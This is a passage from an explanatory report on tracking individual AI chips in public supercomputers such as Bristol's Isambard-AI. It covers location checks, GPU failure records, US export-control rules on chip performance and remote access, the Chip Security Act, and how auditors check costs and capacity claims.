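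Real connections are slower than this, and almost every delay makes the chip look further away. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists indirect routes and network congestion among the causes. The chip's own computing time also adds delay. If it took 5 milliseconds to produce a signature and the verifier couldn't subtract that time, the upper limit on the chip's distance would grow by 500 kilometres. Because a nearby chip can also reply slowly, only a quick reply is strong evidence of where a chip is.

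Avellar and Grunewald point out that an operator could cheat by sending traffic along a longer route to slow the replies down. That can hide where a chip is, but it can't make a distant chip look close. Speeding replies up could do that, and is more dangerous if the verifier estimates distance from typical internet delays, because a private fibre link can be much faster than the typical route. The 100*t* rule is harder to beat, but it assumes ordinary fibre. Radio signals travel through air about one and a half times as fast, so a cautious verifier would use 150*t*. An attacker who took over a landmark server could falsify the timings.

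*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls the method relatively low precision, while Avellar and Grunewald rate its effectiveness as high. Both can be right, because the precision needed depends on the task. Singapore is roughly 2,600 kilometres from Hong Kong, so a chip that responds to a Singapore landmark in under 17 milliseconds can't be in Hong Kong, even by the cautious rule. The method is therefore precise enough to detect a chip that has crossed the South China Sea, but it can't distinguish two racks in one building, so it couldn't show whether Naver had moved a GPU from the public share of its cluster to its own.

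The cost is modest by industry standards. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of under $1 million to develop the firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for a network of landmarks. They add that researchers have already built a rudimentary version for the H100. The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would require some form of location check on exported AI chips.

Tom's Hardware cited a Reuters report in December 2025 that NVIDIA's own software could estimate a GPU's location from communication delays between customers' systems and NVIDIA's servers, about as precisely as ordinary internet geolocation services. Those services often get the city wrong. This imprecision hardly matters for a machine the size of Isambard-AI, because moving its twelve large cabinets out of Bristol would be noticed.

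A single missing chip is a more realistic worry, and a delay check wouldn't directly reveal where it had gone. The new holder would have to connect it to the network and let it respond, which a thief has every reason to avoid. A chip in a warehouse or on a ship can't respond either, because it has no power. In practice, the warning sign is that a chip stops responding, which also happens when chips break.

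### Keeping track as chips fail

The best long record of individual GPUs in a public machine comes from Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee that ran from 2012 until the summer of 2019. In 2020 Ostrouchov and colleagues published a dataset of its GPUs' lifetimes. The serial numbers, locations and life spans came from inventory runs and failure logs, according to *The Use of Variational Inference for Lifetime Data with Spatial Correlations* (2025), a later study that used the data.

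If one inventory lists serial number A in a slot and the next lists B, someone swapped the GPU in between. Repeated inventories therefore give a range of dates for each swap, much as public documents did for the UK chips. Titan's records could also place each GPU in a particular cabinet and cage (a section of the cabinet), according to *Scalable Structural Estimation of Networked Infrastructure* (2026).

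GPU failures were common on the Titan supercomputer. *SSH-Net* (2026) uses a cleaned dataset of 19,319 Titan GPUs and counts only the first failure of each. In 3,093 GPUs, this was a double-bit error, a memory fault too large for the chip to correct automatically. Another 1,127 fell "off the bus", meaning that the server lost contact with them. Together, these failures affected about 22% of the GPUs. According to *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (2023), both kinds were typical signs of failing resistors on the GPU boards and often led to replacement.

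The cleaned data lists slightly more GPUs than the roughly 19,200 positions Titan had for them, which a count of occupied positions would not have shown. Tracking individual GPUs also helped engineers understand the machine, which gave Oak Ridge a practical reason to do it that was unrelated to smuggling or audits. *SSH-Net* finds that GPUs in the top cage of a cabinet were less likely to survive than those in the bottom cage, and earlier work had linked failures to heat.

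Titan is a poor guide to how often newer chips fail, because its resistor problem was specific to its boards. Better evidence comes from Delta, a research system at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois that has A100s and H100s. The H100s are from the same generation as Bristol's chips. About 0.45% of Delta's 1,056 GPUs needed physical replacement each year, according to Avellar and Grunewald. That is only about five GPUs a year, so the true rate could easily be half or double 0.45%. Most of Delta's errors did not require a new chip. *Story of Two GPUs* (2025) reports that staff dealt with them by resetting the whole server, and that 320 GPU hours of useful computing were lost to GPU errors in total. The longest-lasting 5% of errors caused 91% of that loss.

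At Delta's rate, Isambard-AI would need about 25 replacement superchips a year, less than half the number in the earlier illustration. A technician could log that many by hand. But someone could still steal five working superchips a year by writing them off as broken, because a total of 30 replacements would look unremarkable.

Attestation is little help with a dead chip, which can't sign anything. A GPU that has fallen off the bus can't report its UUID either. Often only the printed serial number, one of the weaker identifiers, is left to identify a chip when it leaves the building. A receipt from HPE giving the serial number of each returned board would largely solve this problem.

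Fleet Intelligence only partly tracks replacements. Its inventory report gives enrolment and removal dates for each server, which can hold several GPUs. If HPE replaced one of the four superchips in a Bristol node, the list of identifiers would change but the dates would not, so someone would have to compare the reports from before and after. A broken GPU might also disappear from the list. Since version 1.4, if the agent cannot detect one GPU, it still reports the others; earlier versions could fail to send the server's initial inventory.

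The service keeps better records of whole servers than of individual chips. As of version 1.7, its inventory reports still list machines that the operator has removed, and it logs those it removes automatically after a long time offline. A public operator that adopted the service would still need its own repair log to explain each missing chip.

### Objections from governments and operators

China has objected most publicly. At the end of July 2025, its internet regulator summoned NVIDIA over concerns that the company could track its H20 chips and turn them off remotely, Fortune (2025) reported. NVIDIA denied that its chips had "backdoors" that would allow remote access or control. When it announced Fleet Intelligence that December, it repeated the denial and added that its GPUs had no kill switches or hardware tracking technology. These statements are consistent with the service, which is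 software that the customer installs. NVIDIA also stressed that the service was optional, but it no longer is for the neoclouds that NVIDIA has told to use it.

A British university has a milder version of the same worry, since enrolment would send data about a national research machine to a company in California. The inventory report includes host names, public and private network addresses, and operating-system and driver versions, which would show an attacker how the system is laid out and what software it runs. NVIDIA says the agent collects only data about the machine and its state, and that customers can read the code or inspect sample output before sending anything. This is good reassurance about the agent but weaker reassurance about the cloud service, because customers can't see how NVIDIA stores the data or who looks at it.

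Operators can avoid sending any data. NVIDIA's *Usage* describes an offline mode that saves readings to local files, and a command that stops an enrolled server from exporting data. Offline collection may be the better choice for a publicly owned cluster, at least at first, because the university would get a list of its chips without sending it abroad. But NVIDIA's signed reports come from the cloud service, so an auditor would have to trust the university's local files or check some of the hardware in person.

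Some companies object more to the paperwork than to the data. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an American reseller with customers in Malaysia, told Martin that the wider set of new US export rules was "another hurdle" for customers who had already passed proper screening. But he was willing to adopt Fleet Intelligence if it helped them get approval to buy GPUs.

The remaining concern is uptime. NVIDIA says the agent should use less than 500 megabytes of memory and less than 1% of a server's processor time. That is small, but supercomputer operators have good reason to be cautious, because a brief delay on one node can hold up a job running on a thousand. Bristol could measure the effect on a few nodes before deciding.

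Relying on an outside service to check chips could interrupt a cluster's work, depending on what happens when a check fails. Intel's attestation service sends evidence from NVIDIA GPUs to NVIDIA for checking, and returns an error if NVIDIA's service is unavailable. A cluster that refused to start jobs without a new result would be unable to start any during an outage. Fleet Intelligence only reports the result, so an operator can let the job finish and send someone to inspect the chip.

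## How export controls depend on purchase dates, quantities and users

Whether a seller needed an export licence for a chip can depend on when the chip was shipped. The United States controls exports of many of the accelerator chips in public clusters, and it has changed the rules several times since 2022. For Isambard-AI, however, the supplier did not need a US licence to send the chips to a British university on any plausible delivery date. Who uses the chips could matter more than when they were delivered. Since 19 November 2026, US rules have also covered computing that foreign data centres provide to Chinese companies, even on chips that the data centres bought years earlier.

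### How US law reaches a computer in Bristol

The controls are part of the Export Administration Regulations, which the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces. Each type of controlled product has a classification number. Advanced chips come under 3A090, and computers that contain them come under 4A090. Numbers ending in ".z" are for products listed elsewhere on the control list, such as equipment with encryption, that also have the level of computing power covered by 3A090 or 4A090.

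A licence requirement can apply to an export from the United States, a re-export from one foreign country to another, or an "in-country transfer", which is a change of user or use within one foreign country. If Bristol sold a node to Cambridge, the sale would be an in-country transfer. A sale to a university in Vietnam would be a re-export and would need a US licence even if no American company took part.

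Under US foreign direct product rules, some goods made abroad with American technology are subject to US export controls. National Law Review (2026) explains that a controlled foreign-made chip remains controlled after a manufacturer builds it into a foreign-made board or server. The status of the chips in Isambard-AI therefore does not depend on the country where HPE assembled the cabinets.

The controls can also apply throughout a chip's life. Morgan Lewis' *Charting a Path to US Export Controls Compliance* (2026) advises data centre builders that the rules may cover use, storage, in-country transfers and disposal. HPE has committed to recycling most of Isambard-AI within the UK, which should limit the problem there. But anyone who sent a working superchip abroad after the machine closed would have to check the rules in force at the time, which may be very different from those of 2024.

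### How BIS measures a chip's power

BIS uses a measure called total processing performance (TPP). National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), a lawyers' commentary on the November rule, gives the calculation in words. As a formula, it is:

TPP = 2 × multiply-accumulate operations per second (in trillions) × bit length

A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. The formula counts this as two operations, so it doubles the rate. Chip makers' teraflop figures already count both, so for a GH200 working with 8-bit numbers, the calculation is 1,979 teraflops multiplied by 8, which gives 15,832. The commentary gives the same figure for the H100 and H200.

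The GH200 is half as fast with 16-bit numbers as with 8-bit numbers, but each number is twice as long, so the result, 990 × 16 = 15,840, differs from 15,832 only because of rounding. Multiplying by bit length removes much of the ambiguity that makes Isambard-AI's headline speeds hard to compare. Counting sparsity would still double the result, but the 15,832 figure excludes it.

BIS calls the total TPP of a group of chips "aggregate TPP". For Isambard-AI's 5,448 superchips, it is about 86.3 million, with 2.7 million from phase 1 and 83.6 million from phase 2. A minister who wanted one figure for the whole AIRR could reasonably use aggregate TPP, because it measures Intel and NVIDIA chips on a common scale.

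### Which rules applied in each period

| Date | Main change | Licence to ship GH200s to a British university? |
|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2022 (release) | Controls on advanced chips, aimed mainly at China and Macau | No |
| 17 November 2023 (in force) | More chips and more than 40 destinations | No |
| 15 January 2025 (publication) | AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system | Not in practice, because BIS never enforced it |
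| 15 January 2026 (publication) | Case-by-case review for some chips going to China and Macau | No |
| 19 November 2026 (in force) | Remote access, and licences for five more countries | Not for ordinary research use, but possibly if the chips serve Chinese companies |

The first of these rules primarily targeted China and Macau, according to Mondaq's *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023). It identified controlled chips partly by their interconnect bandwidth, or how fast they could exchange data with other chips. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced the bandwidth test with one for performance density, roughly a chip's computing power relative to its size, so that buyers couldn't get around the limit by combining many smaller chips.

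The 2023 revision also extended the licence requirement to countries through which chips might reach China. The list in Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) includes Vietnam, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE). It doesn't include the UK, Germany, India or South Korea, whose public clusters use the same families of chips. A separate provision required a licence to send controlled chips anywhere to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. According to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), BIS confirmed on 31 May 2026 that this provision was still in force.

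The AI Diffusion Rule would have gone much further. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* set out new controls on chips and on the weights of some AI models (the numbers a model learns in training), with exceptions for destinations that did not raise security concerns. Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of it, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. BIS announced that month that it would not enforce the rule, but left the text in the regulations for another year and a half.

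The Diffusion Rule would have allowed a customer to receive up to 26.9 million TPP (about 1,700 H100s) a year without a licence. To apply that allowance to a computer bought in phases, an exporter would have had to know which year each batch counted towards, making delivery records unusually important. Phase 1 of Isambard-AI would have used about a tenth of a year's allowance, while phase 2 was about three times the limit. The wider exceptions for friendly countries would probably have covered the Bristol computer anyway.

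In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) relaxed part of its controls on China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption against approval with case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. AMD's MI325X narrowly qualifies, with a TPP of 20,919. According to BIS's *News and Updates* (2026), applicants must also show that the sale won't reduce the supply available to American customers, that the Chinese buyer screens its own customers, and that an independent laboratory in the United States has tested the product.

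The UAE is a better example than the UK of why a shipment date can matter. Under the published rules, a chip for a government data centre there needed no licence in early October 2023 but needed one by that December. In July 2026 BIS approved the UAE government and certain companies to receive advanced chips without a licence. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes the current rule as a licence requirement with an exception for transactions that involve only preapproved entities. An auditor who found three identical chips in that data centre would need to know when each was shipped, and to whom, to judge whether it had arrived lawfully.

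### Why the missing dates don't change the result for Bristol

The UK's purchase happened to coincide with the October 2023 rule, which BIS issued on 17 October. The University of Bristol sent the letters announcing HPE's win the next day. The rule took effect on 17 November, a week after the university described the contract as ready for signature. If the law had depended on the contract date, using the date of the award rather than the signature could have put the purchase under different rules.

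The licence requirement applies to the movement of goods, however, so the relevant date is the shipment date. Phase 1 reached Bristol in March 2024, when the October 2023 rule was in force and the UK was not on its list. Phase 2 arrived between mid-2024 and 3 June 2025. The same rule applied throughout that period, and the only complication is the Diffusion Rule. Even if a batch left the factory in late May 2025, after that rule's compliance date, BIS had just said it would not enforce the requirement.

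So the dates that DSIT couldn't give Parliament don't affect whether HPE needed a licence to deliver to Bristol. For a British university buying for its own researchers, the answer is the same for any delivery date between 2023 and 2025. A shipment could still break the rules for another reason, such as passing through a company on the Entity List, BIS's list of parties that need special permission to receive American goods. Checking for this would require the names of the parties, and the exact delivery dates would add little.

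The dates would become more useful if a chip left the UK. For example, if HPE took a faulty superchip back from Bristol and repaired it in another country, the rules in force on the day it crossed the border would apply. The 2023 contract couldn't include that date, but HPE's repair log might.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

For several years, a Chinese company that couldn't buy an advanced American chip could still rent one in another country. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley, BIS had concluded in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, because the customer received no goods, software or technology. Data centres serving Chinese customers then grew quickly in Southeast Asia.

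The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is meant to close that route. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that controlled chips are going to a foreign data centre that provides, or will provide, more than 12 million aggregate TPP to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or Country Group D:5. That group contains 22 countries, including China, Russia and Iran. A supplier also counts as knowing if it is aware of a high probability that the chips are going to such a data centre.

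The rule doesn't cover chips inside the United States because they haven't been exported, so it wouldn't apply to Argonne's planned Solstice and Equinox systems.

Each Isambard-AI superchip has a TPP of 15,832, so access to 758 of them, or 14% of the machine, would exceed the threshold (12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 757.96). Newer chips have a higher TPP, so fewer would exceed it. The table applies the commentary's figures to some of the public or part-public clusters whose chip counts are known.

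| Cluster or batch | Chips | Number that exceeds the threshold | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI, UK | 5,448 GH200s | 758 | 14% |
| JUPITER, Germany | 23,536 GH200s | 758 | 3% |
| Yotta's B200s on India's official list | 8,192 B200s | 334 | 4% |
| Kakao's first-round chips, South Korea | 2,424 B200s | 334 | 14% |
| Naver's second-round B300s, South Korea | 3,112 B300s | 223 | 7% |

The situations in the Indian and South Korean rows could arise in practice, because Yotta and Naver may both be free to use some of these chips commercially. If either rented a few hundred of them to a Chinese company, it would need permission from the US government, even though its own government had helped to pay for the computing.

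Bristol is much less likely to reach the threshold. An AIRR project that spread 10,000 GPU hours evenly over three months would stay under 1% of it. But TPP measures speed and doesn't account for duration. The same project could instead use its hours by running 758 superchips for about 13 hours, and the threshold alone doesn't distinguish that from renting the same chips for a year. A cluster operator planning to give a Chinese-owned firm such a large share of the machine, even briefly, would be wise to ask a lawyer first.

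An operator also can't avoid the threshold by dividing a customer's work between sites, because BIS adds up capacity across "linked data centres", which share resources and workloads as a single system. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that a digital link between sites is enough. Isambard-AI and Dawn share an application website, but they probably don't count as linked if each runs its own jobs.

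### Chips that are already installed

Unlike most export rules, this one can apply to chips bought before it began, because BIS treats a change from a permitted use to a prohibited one as an in-country transfer, even if the chip doesn't move. Whoever makes the change, whether the owner, the operator or someone else, must get a licence. According to Morrison Foerster, this applies even if they had no role in the original export. If Bristol began to provide Chinese companies with the 758 superchips it bought in 2023, the purchase date wouldn't exempt it.

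The purchase date does affect what suppliers must tell the operator. Suppliers who now deliver covered chips without a licence must tell the recipient that switching to the restricted use later would require one, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). Bristol's original chips arrived before this duty existed, but a replacement superchip delivered next month should come with the notice. The same node could then hold three chips delivered without the notice and one delivered with it.

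Data centres that were already serving these companies above the threshold have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue. Otherwise they may "face future export restrictions". WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the rule doesn't identify which existing prohibition those licences would be an exception to. The risk to a public programme is indirect. A cloud company that supplies the AIRR could also have Chinese customers, and if BIS restricted its access to new chips, British researchers might wait longer for theirs.

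Goods already in transit on 19 November can go ahead under the old rules if they arrive within 30 days, by 19 December. A Malaysian company that ordered chips in August would not qualify if its supplier hadn't shipped them by 19 November. To use this clause, a company would want a dated shipping document, since an invoice for the whole system would not be enough.

The dates of past chip deliveries matter most under BIS's new reading of the 2023 controls, which covered exports "for an entity" with Chinese headquarters. BIS now maintains that this always included exports for a Chinese company that was the main remote user of a data centre, meaning it used more than 50% of the computing. It advises companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. A data centre in that position would need to show which chips arrived after 17 November 2023, who rented them and what share of the computing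 each customer used.

The lawyers who have commented on BIS's reading are sceptical. The National Law Review commentary calls it retroactive, and Morrison Foerster describes BIS's claims about past deployments as contestable. WilmerHale adds that BIS supported a separate bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would give it authority over remote access, and that Congress has not passed it. That makes it harder for BIS to argue that it already had the authority. A court might well reject the retroactive part, but a data centre that discarded its 2024 usage records would be taking a risk.

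### Sellers must know their customers' customers

The November rule relies heavily on customer checks. Before it ships chips, a supplier must obtain information about how the data centre screens its own customers, including whether anyone in Macau or a D:5 country directly or indirectly owns or controls them. If the data centre will not or cannot provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of a prohibited use, unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping.

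Holland & Knight note that the rule also covers access for a permitted customer that trains models for a Chinese company or supplies models to one. A British start-up that rented a large part of a cluster to train a model for a client in Shenzhen could therefore fall under the rule.

Before selling a university its next public cluster, HPE or Dell may therefore have to ask who has been using the current one. The AIRR probably has good information about its users, because researchers and firms apply for time and the operator can see which jobs they run. But it may not have recorded each company's ultimate parent, which is what BIS cares about. DSIT would do more for export compliance by keeping a list of users' parent companies than by finding out when each chip in Bristol was bought.

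BIS made one exception, for systems that only rank or recommend products and content, such as those used by online shops. The data centre's supplier must report the arrangement to BIS. A research cluster would rarely qualify, because its users do many other things.

### Licences for five countries, and reports without serial numbers

The same rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, or to transfer them within those countries, whatever the chips are for. BIS considers the risk of diversion there unacceptably high. It can add more countries to the list. It reviews applications case by case, looking partly at how well each country enforces export controls.

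Recipients with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States don't need this licence if the supplier sends BIS monthly reports. National Law Review lists what the reports must contain:

- the parties to the transaction and their ultimate parents;
- the final destination and any additional end users;
- the classification number, product name and SKU (the seller's product code);
- the TPP, quantity and transaction date.

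This list doesn't include serial numbers, and they don't appear in the law firms' detailed accounts of the rule's other provisions. An SKU identifies a product line, so every H200 of the same version would have the same one. BIS could still require serial numbers as a condition of an individual licence.

Parliament could have learned much of what it wanted to know about Isambard-AI from the reports, which would have listed the model, quantity and date for each delivery. They would not reveal a swapped chip, because they give quantities rather than identifying individual chips.

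The rule also makes a chip's designer matter to public buyers. Factories and packaging companies now need a licence to transfer certain advanced chips to any destination, unless the designer has approved or authorised status. Designers from outside a group of allied countries and Taiwan can't qualify as authorised, and Holland & Knight single out Israel as a notable example of a country outside that group. If an Israeli start-up made the best offer for the novel inference chips DSIT plans to buy, DSIT would have to check whether BIS had already approved the designer, or risk delaying the first phase of its next supercomputer.

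### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, could do more than the November rule to make records of individual chips necessary. Eight House members from both parties introduced it on 15 May 2025. According to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025), it would require chip makers to equip chips with location-verification technology before exporting them.

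By late 2026 the bill offered more choice. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), relaying a report by MIT Technology Review, lists facility inspections, company attestations and location signals from the chip itself. An attestation here is a company's formal statement about where its chips are, not the cryptographic proof that a chip can produce. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* describes the requirement as location tracking or inventory monitoring that can prevent diversion.

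These options would require very different records. A location signal comes from a particular chip, so it needs an identifier that the chip can authenticate. An inventory could list serial numbers or just give a count. A company's attestation is only as reliable as the inventory behind it. If Commerce accepted counts alone, the law would add little to what the monthly reports already provide.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies including NVIDIA, opposed the bill. In the *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026), its president, John Neuffer, rejected mandates for "new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms" and warned that they could damage trust in American chips abroad. The warning about trust deserves some weight, given that China's regulator had already summoned NVIDIA over suspected tracking. The objection to untested mechanisms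 is weaker against the version described in November, because inventories and building inspections don't require new on-chip mechanisms.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, replied that prototypes already run on H100s and that NVIDIA itself had called software location checks "technically feasible to develop". It also objected to trade associations' demand that the technology first be proven at global scale. That condition would be hard to meet, because chip makers have little reason to deploy the technology so widely unless required to. Still, a prototype on a few chips doesn't show how often the checks would fail across hundreds of thousands, and a trial in a few large clusters would be a reasonable way to find out.

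Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsors the bill, said NVIDIA's representatives had told him in technical discussions that the company could implement the measures, which is in tension with the industry's position. He recalled them saying, "yeah, of course we can do this." Foster said they never put this in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond when asked to confirm it. His recollection is weak evidence on its own, since he wants the bill to pass. But NVIDIA's decision on 30 November to require Fleet Intelligence at cloud companies outside the United States makes it more believable, at least for the easier options.

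In September, Politico reported that NVIDIA and AMD were seeking changes to the bill, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA, AMD Reportedly Push Trump To Ease China Restrictions In Defense Bill*. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that by November the Senate had included the bill in its version of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, along with two other measures on chips and chipmaking equipment.

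By 4 December 2026, it was close to becoming law. Eastland reported that Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval the negotiators needed, had agreed on 3 December to include all three measures in the final package. Both chambers still had to pass the package, though Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. Negotiators had not released the final text, so the deadlines for Commerce and exporters remained unclear.

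The bill's wording about chips sent abroad suggests that it would apply to future exports. In that case the 5,448 superchips in Bristol would be exempt, but their replacements might not be. The bigger effect would be on the national supercomputer due in 2028. If DSIT buys American chips for it, the supplier may ask the host for an inventory even if DSIT doesn't ask for one. Foster also plans a stricter bill for 2027, which would require an advanced GPU to have a licence to operate and to pass a licence check before it could connect. A public cluster would then need continuing American permission to run, and other governments would have good reason to object.

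### What enforcement cases show about records

BIS's recent penalties for illegal exports show which records investigators depend on. In February 2026 Applied Materials, an American maker of chipmaking equipment, agreed to pay about $252 million over shipments to a Chinese customer. The company had exported to this customer before the customer was added to the Entity List in 2020, and in 2021 and 2022 it shipped more equipment there through South Korea without a licence. The later shipments were illegal because of their date and final destination, so a record that stopped at South Korea would not have shown the violation.

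In June, the German company Bosch settled a case about sensors and software it had supplied to Huawei from outside the United States over four years. US law covered the goods under a foreign direct product rule, the same type of rule that keeps a GH200 under US export controls when it is in a foreign-built server. Bosch reported itself and agreed to pay a penalty of about $36 million, half the value of the goods.

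Neither settlement involved AI chips, but smuggling cases depend on the same facts. In the alleged Super Micro scheme, the paperwork could show that servers had gone to an approved buyer, but finding out whether they were still there required a check on the buyer. BIS's warning signs of diversion, as summarised by Crowell & Moring, also focus on the final destination. They include a customer that gives no final delivery or installation address, and a data centre that can't confirm it has the infrastructure to run what it has ordered.

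Serial numbers are most useful when a chip is found somewhere it should not be. If investigators found a GH200 in a country to which its export required a licence, they could look for its serial number in NVIDIA's or HPE's sales records, which might show which customer had received it. Without the serial number, they would know only that it was one of many thousands of identical chips, including the 5,448 that HPE delivered to Bristol.

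## How auditors check spending, capacity claims and physical inventories

Auditors usually start with a sum of money or a public claim and work towards the hardware, whereas a serial number is most useful to an investigator who has already found a stray chip. For most spending questions, auditors can rely on contracts, invoices and acceptance dates for whole systems. To test a claim about computing capacity, they need the chip model, the number of chips and the number format used for the claimed figure. Of these checks, only a physical inventory, in which someone compares the machine with a list, requires a record of each chip.

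### Two prices for Isambard-AI

The July 2025 launch announcement, republished by insideHPC, called Isambard-AI a £225 million "facility". The university's contract with HPE was worth about £176 million before VAT, according to the Find a Tender notice. Neither document explains the £49 million difference, and the two figures may cover different things.

| Item | In the £176 million contract? | In the £225 million headline? |
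|---|---|---|
| GPUs, network, storage and software | Yes | Almost certainly |
| Modular data centre and backup power | Yes | Probably |
| Five years' support, training and decommissioning | Yes | Unclear |
| VAT | No | Unclear |
| Building work on the site | Unclear | Probably |
| Electricity and the university's own staff | Not listed | Unclear |

VAT at 20% would add £35 million to the contract, and building work could account for the remaining £14 million. The University of Bristol credits Oakland Construction with the site build, Contour with the data centre, and Vertiv and Danfoss with the liquid cooling, but doesn't specify which of them HPE paid.

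Electricity could explain the gap about as well. A five-megawatt machine at full power uses 43.8 million kilowatt-hours a year. At an assumed price of 20p per kilowatt-hour, that would cost £8.8 million a year, or £44 million over five years. Since two unrelated explanations can each account for most of the gap, these estimates can't establish what caused it. An auditor would need the university's project ledger, with payments by supplier and date.

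Some sources may also have reported spending on the whole programme as spending on one machine. STFC's *Design Specifications for AI Research Resource (RR)*, a set of slides from the research council that helped to fund the project, describes Isambard-AI as the main part of the AIRR, "over £300M investment in total". That figure seems to cover the whole AIRR, but the Bristol team's 2024 paper gives it for Isambard-AI alone. Salmon puts the first stage of the AIRR, including both Isambard-AI and Dawn, at £250 million. If Isambard-AI took £225 million of that, only £25 million was left for Dawn.

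The government's accounts are little help as a starting point. In its budget memorandum for 2026–27, DSIT reports a £150.3 million increase for its Digital Economy Unit. It attributes this mainly to the AIRR expansion and to Sovereign AI, a government fund that also buys shares in start-ups. A reader can't tell how much of the increase was for computers.

Two identical budget figures can cover different things. The National Audit Office reports that the £750 million for the next national supercomputer, in Edinburgh, covers construction, five years of running costs and contingency. DSIT has also budgeted £750 million for the AIRR's planned heterogeneous supercomputer, but that covers the system and its data centre, and running costs may be extra.

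### Why a bundle has no price per chip

Because the HPE contract covers so much else, its average of £32,300 per superchip isn't the price of a chip. The notice is consistent with the superchips making up half of the contract's value, which would put them at about £16,100 each, or 80%, which would put them at about £25,800 each.

Which of two bundles looks more expensive can also depend on whether the auditor counts chips or exaflops. The energy department (DESNZ) release *£45M for UK’s first AI supercomputer to accelerate fusion energy* gives the cost of Sunrise and a speed of up to 6.76 exaflops. Sunrise has 672 GPUs, so it cost about £67,000 per GPU, twice the Bristol average. But it cost less per exaflop, at £6.7 million compared with £8.2 million for the Bristol contract. The two measures disagree mainly because Sunrise's chips are about two years newer.

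### How the purchase date affects value

Depreciation spreads the cost of equipment over its useful life, which for a supercomputer is often about five years, according to the National Audit Office. The simplest method charges the same amount every month:

monthly depreciation = (cost − expected resale value) ÷ months of useful life

At the average contract price, the 5,280 superchips in phase 2 account for about £170 million. If they have no resale value, depreciation over 60 months is £2.8 million a month. Depreciation normally begins when equipment is ready for use. An accountant who applied phase 1's start date of March 2024 to the whole machine, instead of using July 2025 for phase 2, would have charged about £45 million too early. The true error would be smaller, because part of the contract pays for support and other services. Recording one start date for each phase is enough to avoid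 it.

The date also determines which market price makes a fair comparison. In his 2024 slides, Gilham compared Isambard-AI with cloud servers from AWS, which cost about $100 an hour for eight H100s, or $12.50 per GPU. At that price, renting the equivalent of phase 2 would have cost $578 million a year. If all 5,448 superchips ran continuously for five years, the HPE contract would come to about 74p per GPU hour before VAT, electricity and the university's staff.

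This comparison overstates the advantage of owning, since no research cluster is busy every hour and a customer that large would negotiate a discount. Still, the gap is wide enough that buying was probably much cheaper at 2024 prices. The same may not be true at other dates. TechRadar's *The UK's AI strategy is missing one crucial piece* reports that rental prices for NVIDIA's latest chips rose by nearly half in two months of 2026. The writer works for a company that sells computing, so the figure needs checking, but either way an auditor would want prices from autumn 2023 to judge a deal made then.

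Delay also reduces value, because a supercomputer is most useful when new. ARCHER2, the current national supercomputer, ranked 22nd in the world when it opened in November 2021. The National Audit Office calculates that it would have ranked 13th if it had opened in May 2020 as planned. Bristol's phase 2 chips may also have lost some of their useful life, since HPE probably ordered them a year or more before the service opened. An auditor could measure that loss from the batch's order, delivery and acceptance dates.

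### What the government promised to multiply by twenty

The government has pledged to expand the AIRR twentyfold by 2030. DSIT's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025) gives a baseline of 21 "AI ExaFLOPS" for the whole AIRR in 2025 and a target of 420 in 2030.

That baseline is the capacity of Isambard-AI alone. The launch announcement, from the same month, gave 23 exaflops for Isambard-AI and Dawn together. Twenty times 23 is 460, so using the lower baseline reduces the target by 40 exaflops, nearly the capacity of two Isambard-AIs. The roadmap may have left Dawn out deliberately, or someone may have reused the Isambard-AI figure.

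Ministers have worded the pledge in other ways. In April 2025 Feryal Clark told the UK Parliament that the AIRR would expand "a further 20 times", on top of the two machines. That June, Lord Vallance told Parliament that the government would increase "the UK's AI compute capacity" twentyfold, a phrase that could include private data centres. The roadmap came later and is the only one of the three that gives a starting figure, so an auditor should probably use it.

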